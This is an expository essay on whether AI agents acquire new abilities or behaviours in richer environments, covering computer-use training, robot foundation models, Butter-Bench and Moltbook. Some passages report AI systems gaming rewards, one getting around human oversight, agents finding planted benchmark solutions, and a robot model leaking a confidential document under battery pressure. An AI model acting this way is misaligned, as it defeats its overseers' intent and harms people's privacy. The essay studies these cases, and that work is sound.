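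XLand's cubes and ramps are very unlike ordinary surroundings. DeepMind's more recent SIMA 2 agent acts in several virtual worlds, including the commercial game Goat Simulator 3. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called this an interesting result, because earlier attempts to train one system to play many games had failed and playing in real time from the picture alone is "hard mode". He was open-minded about its use for robots, but observed that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games", according to NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. Unlike XLand's agents, SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, a model that had already learned from a vast amount of human writing and imagery, so its successes do not show what a learner can get from simulated worlds alone.

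### Giving language models a computer

For language models, the richer world is usually a simulated computer. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models an isolated machine on which to run programs, manage files and use the internet. They tested the models mostly on tasks other than programming, such as solving chemistry problems and following complicated instructions.

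The researchers first gave the models a computer without any further training. Most of the stronger models improved on most subjects. GPT-5's score in mathematics rose from 87.8% to 97.9%, for instance, though in biomedicine it fell from 55.8% to 49.0%. In one task, a model had to write three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no words in common. It wrote a program that searched combinations of phrases until it found some that worked. The weakest model, Qwen3-4B, got worse at mathematics when it had a computer. It took almost twice as many steps as the others on average and made little use of what the computer could do.

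Cheng and colleagues then trained this weak model by reinforcement learning with access to the computer. The tasks were ordinary questions about documents, but the model had to find and read the files containing them, sometimes among irrelevant files. The table shows its scores before and after this training, with and without the computer.

| Subject | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
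| Mathematics | 32.5 → 53.3 | 46.0 → 51.0 |
| Physics | 25.6 → 30.3 | 22.9 → 23.0 |
| Chemistry | 49.3 → 63.3 | 56.4 → 57.8 |
| Biomedicine | 9.4 → 13.2 | 10.2 → 10.8 |
| Long documents | 10.5 → 17.6 | 8.6 → 10.6 |
| Following instructions | 29.0 → 38.7 | 33.7 → 33.7 |

The model learned to use the computer for subjects it had not practised there, an example of wider training producing a general skill. The training had a much smaller effect on what it could do without the computer. A larger model, Qwen3-Coder, gained at most 4.2 points without the computer and lost 3 points on following instructions.

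Qwen3-4B seems to have learned more from working on questions in the computer than from training on the same questions as plain text. After the plain-text training, its mathematics score without the computer rose half as much as it did after training in the computer, and its chemistry score fell by 4 points. Training in the computer also made the model check its work more often, even when it answered without the computer. Phrases such as "let's verify" rose from about 20 per answer to 37. But practising software engineering in the same computer lowered the model's physics score when using the computer from 25.6 to 21.2, so whether the richer setting helped depended on what the model did in it.

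### What counts as more variety?

The position paper *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* describes three ways to widen an agent's experience. An agent learning to file expense claims could make more attempts at the same claims, handle many kinds of claim on the same website, or work on websites with different buttons, rules and error messages. The paper argues that only different rules teach an agent to cope when the rules change, though it does not test this claim. By its standard, XLand in 2021 mainly offered more tasks, while AdA's changing rules came closer to offering new environments.

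Experiments so far give the idea some support. In the survey *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) report that training on a mixture of web browsing, simulated physical tasks, tool use and programming improved agents' performance on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. But each added environment tends to help less than the last, and as environments become more varied, no single way of learning works best in all of them.

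The variety of a set of environments is also hard to measure. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, find that researchers have good methods for checking whether an environment works correctly but have done much less work on measuring variety. They list laws relating environments to abilities as a future goal. A threshold of variety would therefore be as hard to find for agents as for models trained on text.

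### Answers that agents find and ignore

Richer surroundings can change an agent's behaviour only if the agent responds to what is in them. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by placing solutions to the tasks in the agents' environments. In Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, which cover command-line work and software repairs, they put a file containing the complete solution in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents manage simulated email, notes and calendars, they added a command that gave the solution and was described that way in the help text. They then counted how often agents came across the solution and how often they acted on it.

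| Test | Came across the solution | Opened, ran or requested it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | At most 6.3% |

One model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, saw the description of the AppWorld command in 97.5% of its runs and used the command in 0.5%.

Agents that left an answer file unused do not seem to have done so out of scruple or because they suspected a trap. Engländer and colleagues had another model read what the agents wrote after coming across a solution. It found no case in which an agent rejected the solution out of suspicion, and in most cases the agent did not mention the solution at all. A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of what drives it, but two other results support the same conclusion. Agents did use the solution when the researchers put it in their instructions. And when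 gpt-oss-120b had more time to reason, its rate of using the file on Terminal-Bench rose from 11% to 37%, which should not happen if it had been holding back deliberately.

When Engländer and colleagues added a file editor to the basic command line, agents completed more tasks but were less likely to look at a solution they had found. The researchers think that agents with a specialised tool use it in the way they have learned, without first examining their surroundings.

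They also compared broad with narrow training. They fine-tuned copies of one model on successful attempts at either a wide range of command-line tasks or only AppWorld tasks, which resemble a small part of that range. Both kinds of copy then got ten attempts at each new AppWorld task. The broadly trained copies used the planted solution at least once on 41.5% of the tasks, and the narrowly trained ones did so on fewer than 30%, even though they had practised in AppWorld.

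Broader training did not help on every task. On software repairs, a copy of the model trained on that kind of task used the planted solutions more often than the copy trained on command-line tasks. Three attempts to train models to be more curious also failed, including one that made files disappear and reappear partway through a task.

These results suggest that a present-day agent will often carry on as before, rather than sharply change its behaviour, when its surroundings offer it something new. But surprises could still come later. An agent that has passed by a password or a security hole a thousand times without exploiting it may only have failed to register it, and a more attentive successor could behave differently in the same situation. None of the models in the study was among the strongest now available, and the benefit from extra reasoning suggests that stronger ones may notice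 more.

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

When a model improves after reinforcement learning, it may have gained a new ability, or it may simply have become more reliable at something it could already do occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate is

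pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. With one success in ten attempts, pass@1 is 10% and pass@5 is 50%. Researchers then average over all the problems in a test.

A model can improve at pass@1 while getting worse at pass@k for large k. For example, an untrained model might solve each of ten test problems in 5% of attempts. If, after training, it solves seven of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other three, its pass@1 rises from 5% to 63%, but its pass@100 falls from over 99% to 70%.

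In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models when both had a few attempts per problem, but worse when both had many. They concluded that the training they studied mostly made models more likely to follow lines of reasoning that the original models could already produce.

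Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia disputed this later the same year in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer than usual and on a wider mix of tasks, including logic puzzles as well as mathematics and programming. On many tasks, their model kept its lead over the original at large k, and it solved some problems that the original failed in every attempt. The gains tended to be largest on tasks where the original model did worst.

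The two findings are compatible if short or narrow training concentrates a model on what already works, while long and varied training can take it beyond that. Engländer and colleagues' results fit this, although they fine-tuned their models on successful attempts rather than using reinforcement learning. On the AppWorld tasks, the narrowly trained copies had a higher pass@1 than the broadly trained ones (44.2% against 34.5%) but a lower pass@10 (65.8% against 69.0%). This suggests that broad training preserves a wider range of approaches, though ten attempts are too few to show what happens after hundreds.

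Pass@k is an imperfect test of whether a model has an ability. Someone who guesses at random on four-option questions will get about 99% of them right at least once in 16 tries. A language model also gives nearly every sequence of words some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it would answer almost any question correctly. On long tasks, a modest gain in reliability at each step can turn almost certain failure into regular success. Training may only have made each step more reliable, but users would see this as a new ability, so the distinction matters little in practice.

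The dispute matters to premise 4 because it affects whether forecasters can learn about a future model's behaviour by testing the present one. If Yue and colleagues are right about most training, that behaviour is already among the present model's rare outputs, and testers could find some of it by sampling many times. Where Liu and colleagues are right, the behaviour may not exist until after the further training.

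### New skills and loopholes

Game-playing programs are the clearest cases of learners going beyond what anyone had shown them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people working on them. In one, AlphaGo played a move called a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, on move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go players learn to use a shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line, but AlphaGo went on to win. David Silver, who led the project, also recalls that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days by playing against itself. It rediscovered the standard corner patterns that people had developed over many centuries, then abandoned some of them for its own, which professionals now study. Dharna and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can create new knowledge.

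The collection also includes less admirable cases. One system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations in the game because they made it look successful. Another got around human oversight of a physical manipulation task.

The collection can't be used to estimate what share of such surprises are new skills and what share exploit a badly specified reward. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases into five partly overlapping groups. Two are mainly about achievements, in superhuman performance and in scientific discovery. Two are about systems that gamed a reward or broke through a limit their designers had relied on, and the fifth is about similar failures in large models trained on internet data. The researchers chose cases for being surprising and mostly left out tests staged to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody kept a list of the training runs in which nothing odd happened, so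 the cases do not show how common either kind of surprise is.

Some surprises belong to both kinds. Riding on a box took skill in handling objects, but it also exploited a flaw in the simulator. Trial-and-error search produced both box riding and move 37, and they differ mostly in how well the reward captured what people wanted. In Go, the rules define winning completely, so any unexpected way to win is an achievement. In an example from Dharna and colleagues, a household robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter could earn reward by hiding things under the table. As developers move from closed games to open-ended work, where nobody can write down everything that matters, loopholes should make up a larger share of the surprises unless rewards improve.

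With more training, agents sometimes stop exploiting a loophole. In one XLand test, an agent earned reward while it wasn't holding a sphere and the sphere wasn't touching the floor at the bottom of a slope. A fourth-generation agent kept lifting the sphere and dropping it, collecting reward during each fall. Fifth-generation agents threw it up the slope and blocked it with their bodies, often trapping it against a wall for the rest of the game. This was the solution the designers intended, but the agents adopted it only because it earned more reward than repeatedly dropping the sphere.

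## What happens when models are given robot bodies?

The agents in XLand had bodies only inside a simulation. A real body might matter more. Some philosophers and linguists have argued that a system that learns only from words cannot know what the words are about. If they are right, cameras and arms would give a model something that no amount of reading could.

### Dictionaries, octopuses and robots

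In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything to the computer itself. He imagined somebody trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese, so that each entry leads only to more entries. Harnad proposed tying some basic symbols to the senses. A system that could recognise horses and stripes by sight could then learn from words alone that a zebra is a striped horse.

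This solution leaves a large role for text, since only some words need direct contact with the world, and many models now train on pictures too. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière go further in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), arguing that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. They say grounding depends on whether a model's internal states carry information about the world and whether training has shaped them to do so. Text can pass on some of this information because, for example, people who had seen horses wrote about them.

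The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related case in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) with a thought experiment. Two people on separate desert islands exchange messages along an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't give a useful answer because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

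But the octopus had read only two people's messages, while language models have read thousands of writers on bears, sticks and weapons, and can give sensible advice. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, which text can convey. Still, a model that can explain how to tie two sticks together may be unable to tie them.

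Venkatesh Rao is also sceptical about superhuman AI partly because it lacks a body. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* (2022), he argued that text from the internet is not about anything in the way that an infant's visual field is about the world. He thinks AI lacks "worldlike experiences", and that to have them it would need a particular place in space and time and a physical self that it had reason to protect. He thought a dangerous superhuman AI of this kind was about as likely as ghosts turning out to be real.

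Rao's critics replied that if powerful agency requires a body, people can build one. A simulated body might also be enough, so the number of robots would not limit the number of such AIs. Rao would therefore have to show that nobody will ever build an embodied AI, that it could not do great harm, or that it would not want to. The critics' reply does not establish that a body would give a model new powers, which experiments would have to test.

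### From pictures and words to movement

Developers of general-purpose robots now mostly use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. They start from a model that has already learned from pictures and text, so it can identify a fridge and describe how to open it. They then train it on recordings of robots at work, usually with a person steering by remote control. The model learns to predict the operator's commands, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. In symbols, training adjusts the weights to maximise the average of

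log π(next H commands | recent images and joint positions, instruction)

where π is the probability that the model gives to those commands.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. A vision-language model with 4 billion weights interprets the scene, and a smaller network with 860 million weights, called an action expert, produces the movements. The action expert outputs 50 commands at a time, enough for one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of them, then the model interprets the scene again and produces a new batch.

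There is often more than one good way to pick up a cup, and the average of a grasp from the left and a grasp from the right might miss it altogether. The action expert therefore learns to turn random noise into one plausible movement. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GigaBrain-0.7*, give the formula for a similar system. During training, software mixes a recorded movement a with random noise ε,

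mixture = τa + (1 − τ)ε

for values of τ between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement. When the robot is working, the network starts with pure noise and moves in the predicted direction in a few small steps (five, for π0.7).

For long tasks, a separate planner can break an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door". π0.7 can also receive a computer-generated picture of how the scene should look after each step.

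### Learning from films of people

Robot recordings are expensive because somebody usually has to steer the robot, whereas people can easily film themselves doing chores. But a hand looks and moves very differently from a robot's gripper, and models have had trouble learning from such films. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at Physical Intelligence and Georgia Tech tested whether more varied robot training would help models learn from them.

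The researchers prepared six versions of π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7. One had no robot training. Four had trained on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the combinations of place and task that the company had recorded with the type of robot used in the tests. The sixth had trained on all of these plus recordings from many other types of robot. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of each version on robot recordings of tasks similar to the test, and another on an equal mix of those recordings and human video.

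For the video, people wore head and wrist cameras while they repeated the chores, for 14 hours in total. Software tracked their hands in three dimensions, so the model could treat a hand as one more kind of robot arm. Each test involved something that only the human video showed. The scores below are for π0.5 with its full robot training.

| Test | Shown only in the human video | Without human video | With human video |
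|---|---|---|---|
| Putting spice bottles on a rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Putting eggs in cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

Without training on the video, the robot could put eggs in cartons but did not sort them by colour. The video improved the robot's control of movement as well as its planning. When only the planner had learned from the video, the part that controlled movement sometimes responded to "pick up the spice bottle" by picking up a bottle that was already in place.

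Human video did not help the versions with 25% of the robot training or none. On the dresser test, it did not help the version with 50% either, and may have made it somewhat worse. The versions with 75% or more gained a lot from human video, and adding recordings from other types of robot increased the benefit further. Wider robot training hardly improved egg sorting without human video, so its benefit seems to have come from making the models better at learning from people.

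This is the closest robotics has come to the threshold in premise 2. It makes forecasting difficult, because a developer who tried human video on a narrowly trained model would have concluded that the video was useless.

Kareer and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' internal responses to human and robot scenes. They plotted these responses with t-SNE, which turns long lists of numbers into points on a flat map and puts similar lists close together. In the model without robot training, responses to human and robot scenes formed separate clusters. The clusters overlapped more as robot training became more varied. The researchers infer that a model with varied robot training represents a task in much the same way whether a person or a robot performs it, so what it learns from one body carries over to another. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation, because they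 did not interfere with the overlap to see whether the benefit disappeared.

The results are also too noisy to show how sudden the change was. The researchers made only 20 to 40 attempts per experiment, and two of the four tests gave credit only for complete success. With a success rate near 50%, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two such scores by 11 to 16 percentage points. The gain on the spice test is too large to be explained by chance, but with such noisy scores at only six levels of training, we can't tell whether it was a jump or a steady climb. Adding more places and tasks presumably also added more hours of recordings, so variety and quantity would have risen together.

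### Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms

In a later experiment with π0.7, Ai and colleagues tested the effect of data variety separately from quantity. They trained one copy without the 20% of their robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random 20%, so both had the same amount of data. On short tasks that the company had not collected data for, the copy trained without the most varied data did much worse than the other.

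More variety could also do harm if a model couldn't tell good examples from bad ones. The researchers trained models to fold laundry on the best 30% of their recordings, the best 50%, the best 80%, and all of them. Without labels, a model could get worse as clumsier recordings were added. When the researchers labeled each recording with its speed, its quality and any mistakes, the models kept improving, and a user could ask for fast work of the highest quality.

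π0.7's most striking result was folding shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are long, heavy industrial arms. The company had recorded laundry folding mostly on a pair of much lighter arms, and never on these. To judge how hard the task was, Ai and colleagues asked ten of their most experienced operators to try it. The operators had steered robots for 375 hours on average but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts, and π0.7 succeeded in 80%.

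π0.7 adapted its method to the robot instead of just copying what people had done with the lighter arms. Operators of those arms usually tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 brought the heavier arms straight down, which suits them better. It also changed how it put a shirt in a bag. In the recordings, one arm held the bag open while the other put the shirt in. On a robot with only one, larger arm, π0.7 picked up the shirt and placed it in the bag.

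π0.7 needed help with longer unfamiliar tasks. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when told to, but it could load the fryer if a person talked it through each step ("pick up the sweet potato", "open the air fryer"). The researchers then trained a planner on the person's instructions. The robot did about as well with the planner as with the person, though nobody had recorded any new movements for it to imitate.

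It is hard to tell how new these abilities are. Ai and colleagues did not deliberately collect robot data for the unfamiliar tasks, and they excluded recordings of their generalisation tests from the training data. But they accept that such a large collection may contain related skills under other labels, and they know that similar kitchen appliances appeared in human video and outside datasets. They suggest that the model may mostly be "remixing" skills, which they regard as the essence of the ability they want. If so, someone with a complete index of the skills in the training data could in principle list the combinations to expect, but no such index exists and the number of combinations would be enormous.

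### Sudden or gradual, sought or unsought

The company GigaAI trained GigaBrain-0.7 on more than 37,000 hours of data covering 16 kinds of robot body. Ye and colleagues report that as they increased the amount of robot data, the model's fruit handling improved fairly smoothly, while its folding of crumpled clothes improved much more sharply. They describe the overall pattern as capabilities emerging with scale. But folding takes many steps, so strict scoring may explain some of the sharp improvement, as it does in language tests. The model's error on held-out data fell consistently as they added training data.

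The same model did worse on tasks outside its training. Without extra training for particular tasks, it succeeded in about 63% of attempts at familiar complex tasks on one robot and 27% at unfamiliar ones. On another robot, the figures were about 58% and 13%. The two sets contained different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. π0.7's success rate fell less, from over 90% on many familiar tasks to between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot.

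The designers were looking for all the headline abilities. Kareer and colleagues built four tests to detect learning from people, and Ai and colleagues set out to see whether skills would transfer to other robots. Nobody discovered later that a robot had acquired an unplanned aim or an unsuspected ability. The surprises were in how the robots did the tasks, such as the straight-down grasp, which nobody had demonstrated for that task with those arms.

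Unexpected methods can still cause trouble, as the loopholes in simulated worlds did. The success rates in these experiments measure only whether the robot did what people asked, so they would not show how often it did something else they disliked.

### What a new body still demands

*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) examines what such scores leave out. Its "embodiment gap" is the gap between what robots can share, such as a model or a set of recordings, and what one particular robot needs to act. Someone may have to connect the model's plans to skills the robot has, match the model's commands to the robot's controls, adjust how the robot touches things, and make sure it can stop safely and recover from mistakes.

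The same command can have different physical effects on different robots. When told to move its gripper slightly forward, one robot may press harder than another, so that an object slips or the robot uses too much force. An arm that follows a path recorded on a different arm may fail to reach the target or may hit something. A model cannot predict how much a robot's fingers will slip from the lengths of its arms and the positions of its joints alone.

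Domae and colleagues sorted 21 systems, or groups of related systems, by where most of the remaining work lay. They placed none under safety and recovery. They stress that this means safety and recovery has not yet become a central aim of research on these models, not that the problem is solved. The sorting involved judgement, and the three researchers who did it independently all agreed on the placement of only 10 of the 21.

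They also checked what developers had published about nine groups of systems. For seven groups, they could not find how often people had intervened or how often the robot had to stop or recover. A high score might therefore depend heavily on human intervention. This gap matters for premise 5 because the unreported interventions are where evidence of dangerous surprises would appear.

π0.7 narrows the embodiment gap, since it folded shirts on arms for which it had no laundry data. It had trained on other tasks with those arms, though, so the pairing of body and task was new, but not the body itself. A robot that fails one time in five would also need a lot of supervision in a home.

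The shortage of data may also delay models' embodied experience. Domae and colleagues cite the roboticist Ken Goldberg, who points out that there is no equivalent of the internet for camera images paired with robot commands. He expects useful data to accumulate only once good engineering has made robots reliable enough to keep working. If models can learn from human video, they will need less of this data, but Kareer and colleagues found that a model needs varied robot training before it can learn from such video.

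### A language model on wheels

A company can also put an ordinary language model in charge of a robot without training it on robot data. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues did this for *Butter-Bench* (2025) at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in practical jobs. Their robot was a small wheeled platform with a camera, a tray and no arms. The model received photographs and a map, and could give commands such as drive, rotate, wait, send a message or return to the charger. The robot's overall job was to deliver butter when asked to "pass the butter", and five smaller tests covered parts of that job.

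Each model tried each task five times. Three people who did not know the tasks or the building beforehand steered the same robot with the same commands. The table shows success rates for the three best models and for the people.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which bag holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
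| Notice that the customer has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the customer takes the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Each task had five attempts, so one lucky run adds 20 percentage points to a score. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60% on route planning to luck, because the robot kept aiming through walls and eventually drifted around the right corner. Some failures were also more sensible than the scores suggest. For example, Claude suspected the correct bag, but got lost trying to get a better view and gave up. Much stronger models have replaced all of these since October 2025, so the scores don't show how well a current model would do.

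Training for robot work did not obviously help. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had fine-tuned to reason about physical situations, averaged 27%, lower than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the robot version may have started from a smaller model, which could account for its lower score.

Like the infants who had only just learned to walk, the models that had the worst accidents did not know what their bodies could do. One model tried to drive the robot down a flight of stairs. It avoided stairs once the researchers told it that it had wheels, but it often could not tell stairs from ramps. On one occasion, a model moved closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning, misjudged the distance and drove over the edge, an error that would only have produced a wrong statement from a chatbot.

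Sharrock and colleagues also tested whether a robot's need for power could put a model under pressure. They let the battery run low, led the model to believe the charger was broken, and offered to fix it in return for a picture of a confidential document on someone's laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, though it may not have understood the document was confidential. GPT-5 declined to share what was on the screen but revealed where the open laptop was. There was no comparison with a full battery, so these cases do not show that the threat to the robot's power affected either model.

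A real fault during early development inspired this test. The charging dock stopped working while Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, was running the robot with its battery at 19%. The software kept repeating the instruction to dock, and every attempt failed. The model's messages began as sensible troubleshooting advice but turned into pages of melodrama, including an emergency announcement, notes for a robot therapy session with a diagnosis of "docking anxiety", and a musical about its failure to dock.

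Sharrock and colleagues were worried at first, but they could not reproduce the episode with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt. The monologue reads like a parody of robot fiction, which was presumably in the older model's training data, and it is poor evidence that the model felt distress or wanted to survive. But the episode shows that a broken charger and a repeated instruction can produce behaviour that nobody had thought to test for, without any change to a model's weights.

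## What have unchanged models done in richer surroundings?

The model that wrote a musical about a broken charging dock was responding to the text in its context, which by then was mostly failed attempts and its own melodramatic messages. People now leave agents running for weeks with access to notes, tools and other agents, so a fixed model's surroundings can change much more.

### How behaviour can change when weights do not

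What a language model does next depends on its weights and on its context, which is all the text it can currently read. If θ stands for the weights, an agent picks its action at step t at random, with probabilities

π_θ(action | context at step t)

and the context then grows:

context at step t + 1 = context at step t + action + result

An agent's actions become part of its next input. If it writes "the supplier is stalling us", it will read that sentence again at later steps and be more likely to treat the supplier's next delay as deliberate. Small early differences can therefore grow over a long run, even between two copies of one model.

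A context has limited room, so developers let agents save notes in files and read them later. A suspicion about the supplier can then carry over into later conversations. Tools let an agent do more, but they also add to what it reads, since every search or command returns text. Messages from other agents enter the context just as a user's do. If one agent finds a shortcut and describes it, every agent that reads the description can use it immediately, without training.

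*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 proof by Wolf and colleagues that if a model gives a behaviour any probability at all, some prompt of limited length can bring that behaviour out. The proof concerns prompts designed to do this, and ordinary surroundings rarely push a model so strongly towards one behaviour. Still, it means that good behaviour in one setting cannot guarantee good behaviour in every other.

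### The religion on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents are supposed to post. The agents run on OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. The owner describes the agent's personality in one file, and Moltbook supplies other files with instructions for using the site. A timer called a heartbeat prompts the agent at intervals to read the forum and decide whether to post.

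*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within three days. Accounts debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism, published manifestos declaring humanity obsolete, and seemed to be inventing a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", and Andrej Karpathy was almost as impressed. If the agents had done all this unprompted, Moltbook would be good evidence for premise 4, because nobody had ever tested a model among 150,000 others.

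Doubts arose quickly. Researchers at Wiz, a security company, found that anyone could access Moltbook's database, which showed that about 17,000 human accounts were operating the 1.5 million agents the site then claimed. Reporters at 404 Media found that a person could post directly as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, looked into several of the most widely shared screenshots. He traced some to human marketing accounts and found that others showed posts that did not exist on the site.

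Li used the timing of posts to estimate how much people were steering the agents. An agent that posts only when its timer wakes it should leave fairly even gaps, whereas a person who steps in to prompt it will do so at odd times. For each account, Li calculated

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

Suppose two accounts both post every four hours on average. If the first leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours, its coefficient of variation is 0.16. If the second leaves gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 14, 0.5 and 5 hours, its coefficient is 1.33. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts that posted at least five times in the first two weeks, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and 29.9% fell in between. The other 82% of accounts had posted too little to classify.

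A security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours at the start of February, and Li used the shutdown to check the method. The site cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts with attentive owners should have come back first, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site returned had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But Li also reports that the share of autonomous accounts rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and says this is because such agents did not need reconnecting. The two explanations conflict, so the shutdown supports the method less strongly than Li suggests.

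Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six themes that had attracted attention, and compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Promoting cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold |
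| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold |

None of the six began with a clearly autonomous account. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with, though some readers took it as a sign of affection or ownership. The falls are weaker evidence, because trends on any forum fade within days, whoever starts them. Li also treats the sophistication of the first post about consciousness as a sign that a person wrote it, but language models write fluently about consciousness whenever a prompt steers them toward it.

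Irregular timing is a doubtful sign of human direction, too. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined the 100 busiest agents that were still active after 40 days, counting comments as well as posts. Ninety-nine had irregular timing, yet they acted in bursts so fast that only a program could have produced them. Moltbook also changed its instructions on 5 February, telling agents to check the site every 30 minutes instead of every four hours. An agent that posted at every check, for eight days on the old schedule and five on the new one, would have a coefficient of about 1.2, so Li's method would class it as human-influenced even if its owner had never intervened.

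The 54.8% figure is therefore probably too high, and nobody knows the true share. The better reasons to doubt the religion and the manifestos are that people could easily post as agents, and that several of the best-known examples turned out to be the work of people or not to exist. Even an agent that posted about Crustafarianism without help may only have been continuing a joke started by its owner or another agent's owner.

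### Did contact change the agents?

Regardless of who started the famous threads, tens of thousands of agents were reading one another's posts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether this changed the agents. The researchers converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so they could measure how much any two posts differed.

They first compared the earlier and later halves of each agent's posts. Most agents changed little, and the most active agents changed the least. The agents did not change in a common direction, and they were as likely to move away from the forum's average post as towards it.

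Next they tested whether agents wrote more of what other agents had voted for. They took ten posts by an agent and picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. They then checked which group the agent's next ten posts resembled. With d for the distance in meaning between the averages of two groups of posts, their measure was

net progress = [d(next, low) − d(now, low)] − [d(next, high) − d(now, high)]

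This measure is positive if an agent moves away from its unpopular posts and towards its popular ones. The results centred on zero, and they looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. The shuffled scores provide a comparison because an agent's topics will drift a little anyway, sometimes towards a popular post by chance.

The third test examined direct contact by comparing the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on a post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later ones were no closer to the post it had commented on than one would expect from a random post published the same day. Li, Li and Zhou conclude that the agents interacted without influencing one another.

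Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, studied a month of data on 148,000 agents and reached a different conclusion. They found that 71% of the agents they could assess wrote less like their stated personalities after their most popular post than before it. Comments were also more often hostile under hostile posts (13.7%) than under other posts (3.6%). When automated posts for trading a digital token flooded the site, some agents objected, including some in communities the posts had not reached.

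The objections show that agents responded to what was on the forum, at least in the text they produced. The drift after a popular post is weaker evidence of this, because Feng and colleagues report no comparison with a randomly chosen post. Agents were moving away from their stated personalities during their first week anyway, so a comparison around almost any date might show the same drift. Token posts, which made up 57% of all posts in the data, may also have contributed, since an agent whose owner set it to trading tokens would suddenly seem to have lost its personality. Hostile comments might also be a response to a provocative subject rather than to the hostility of the post.

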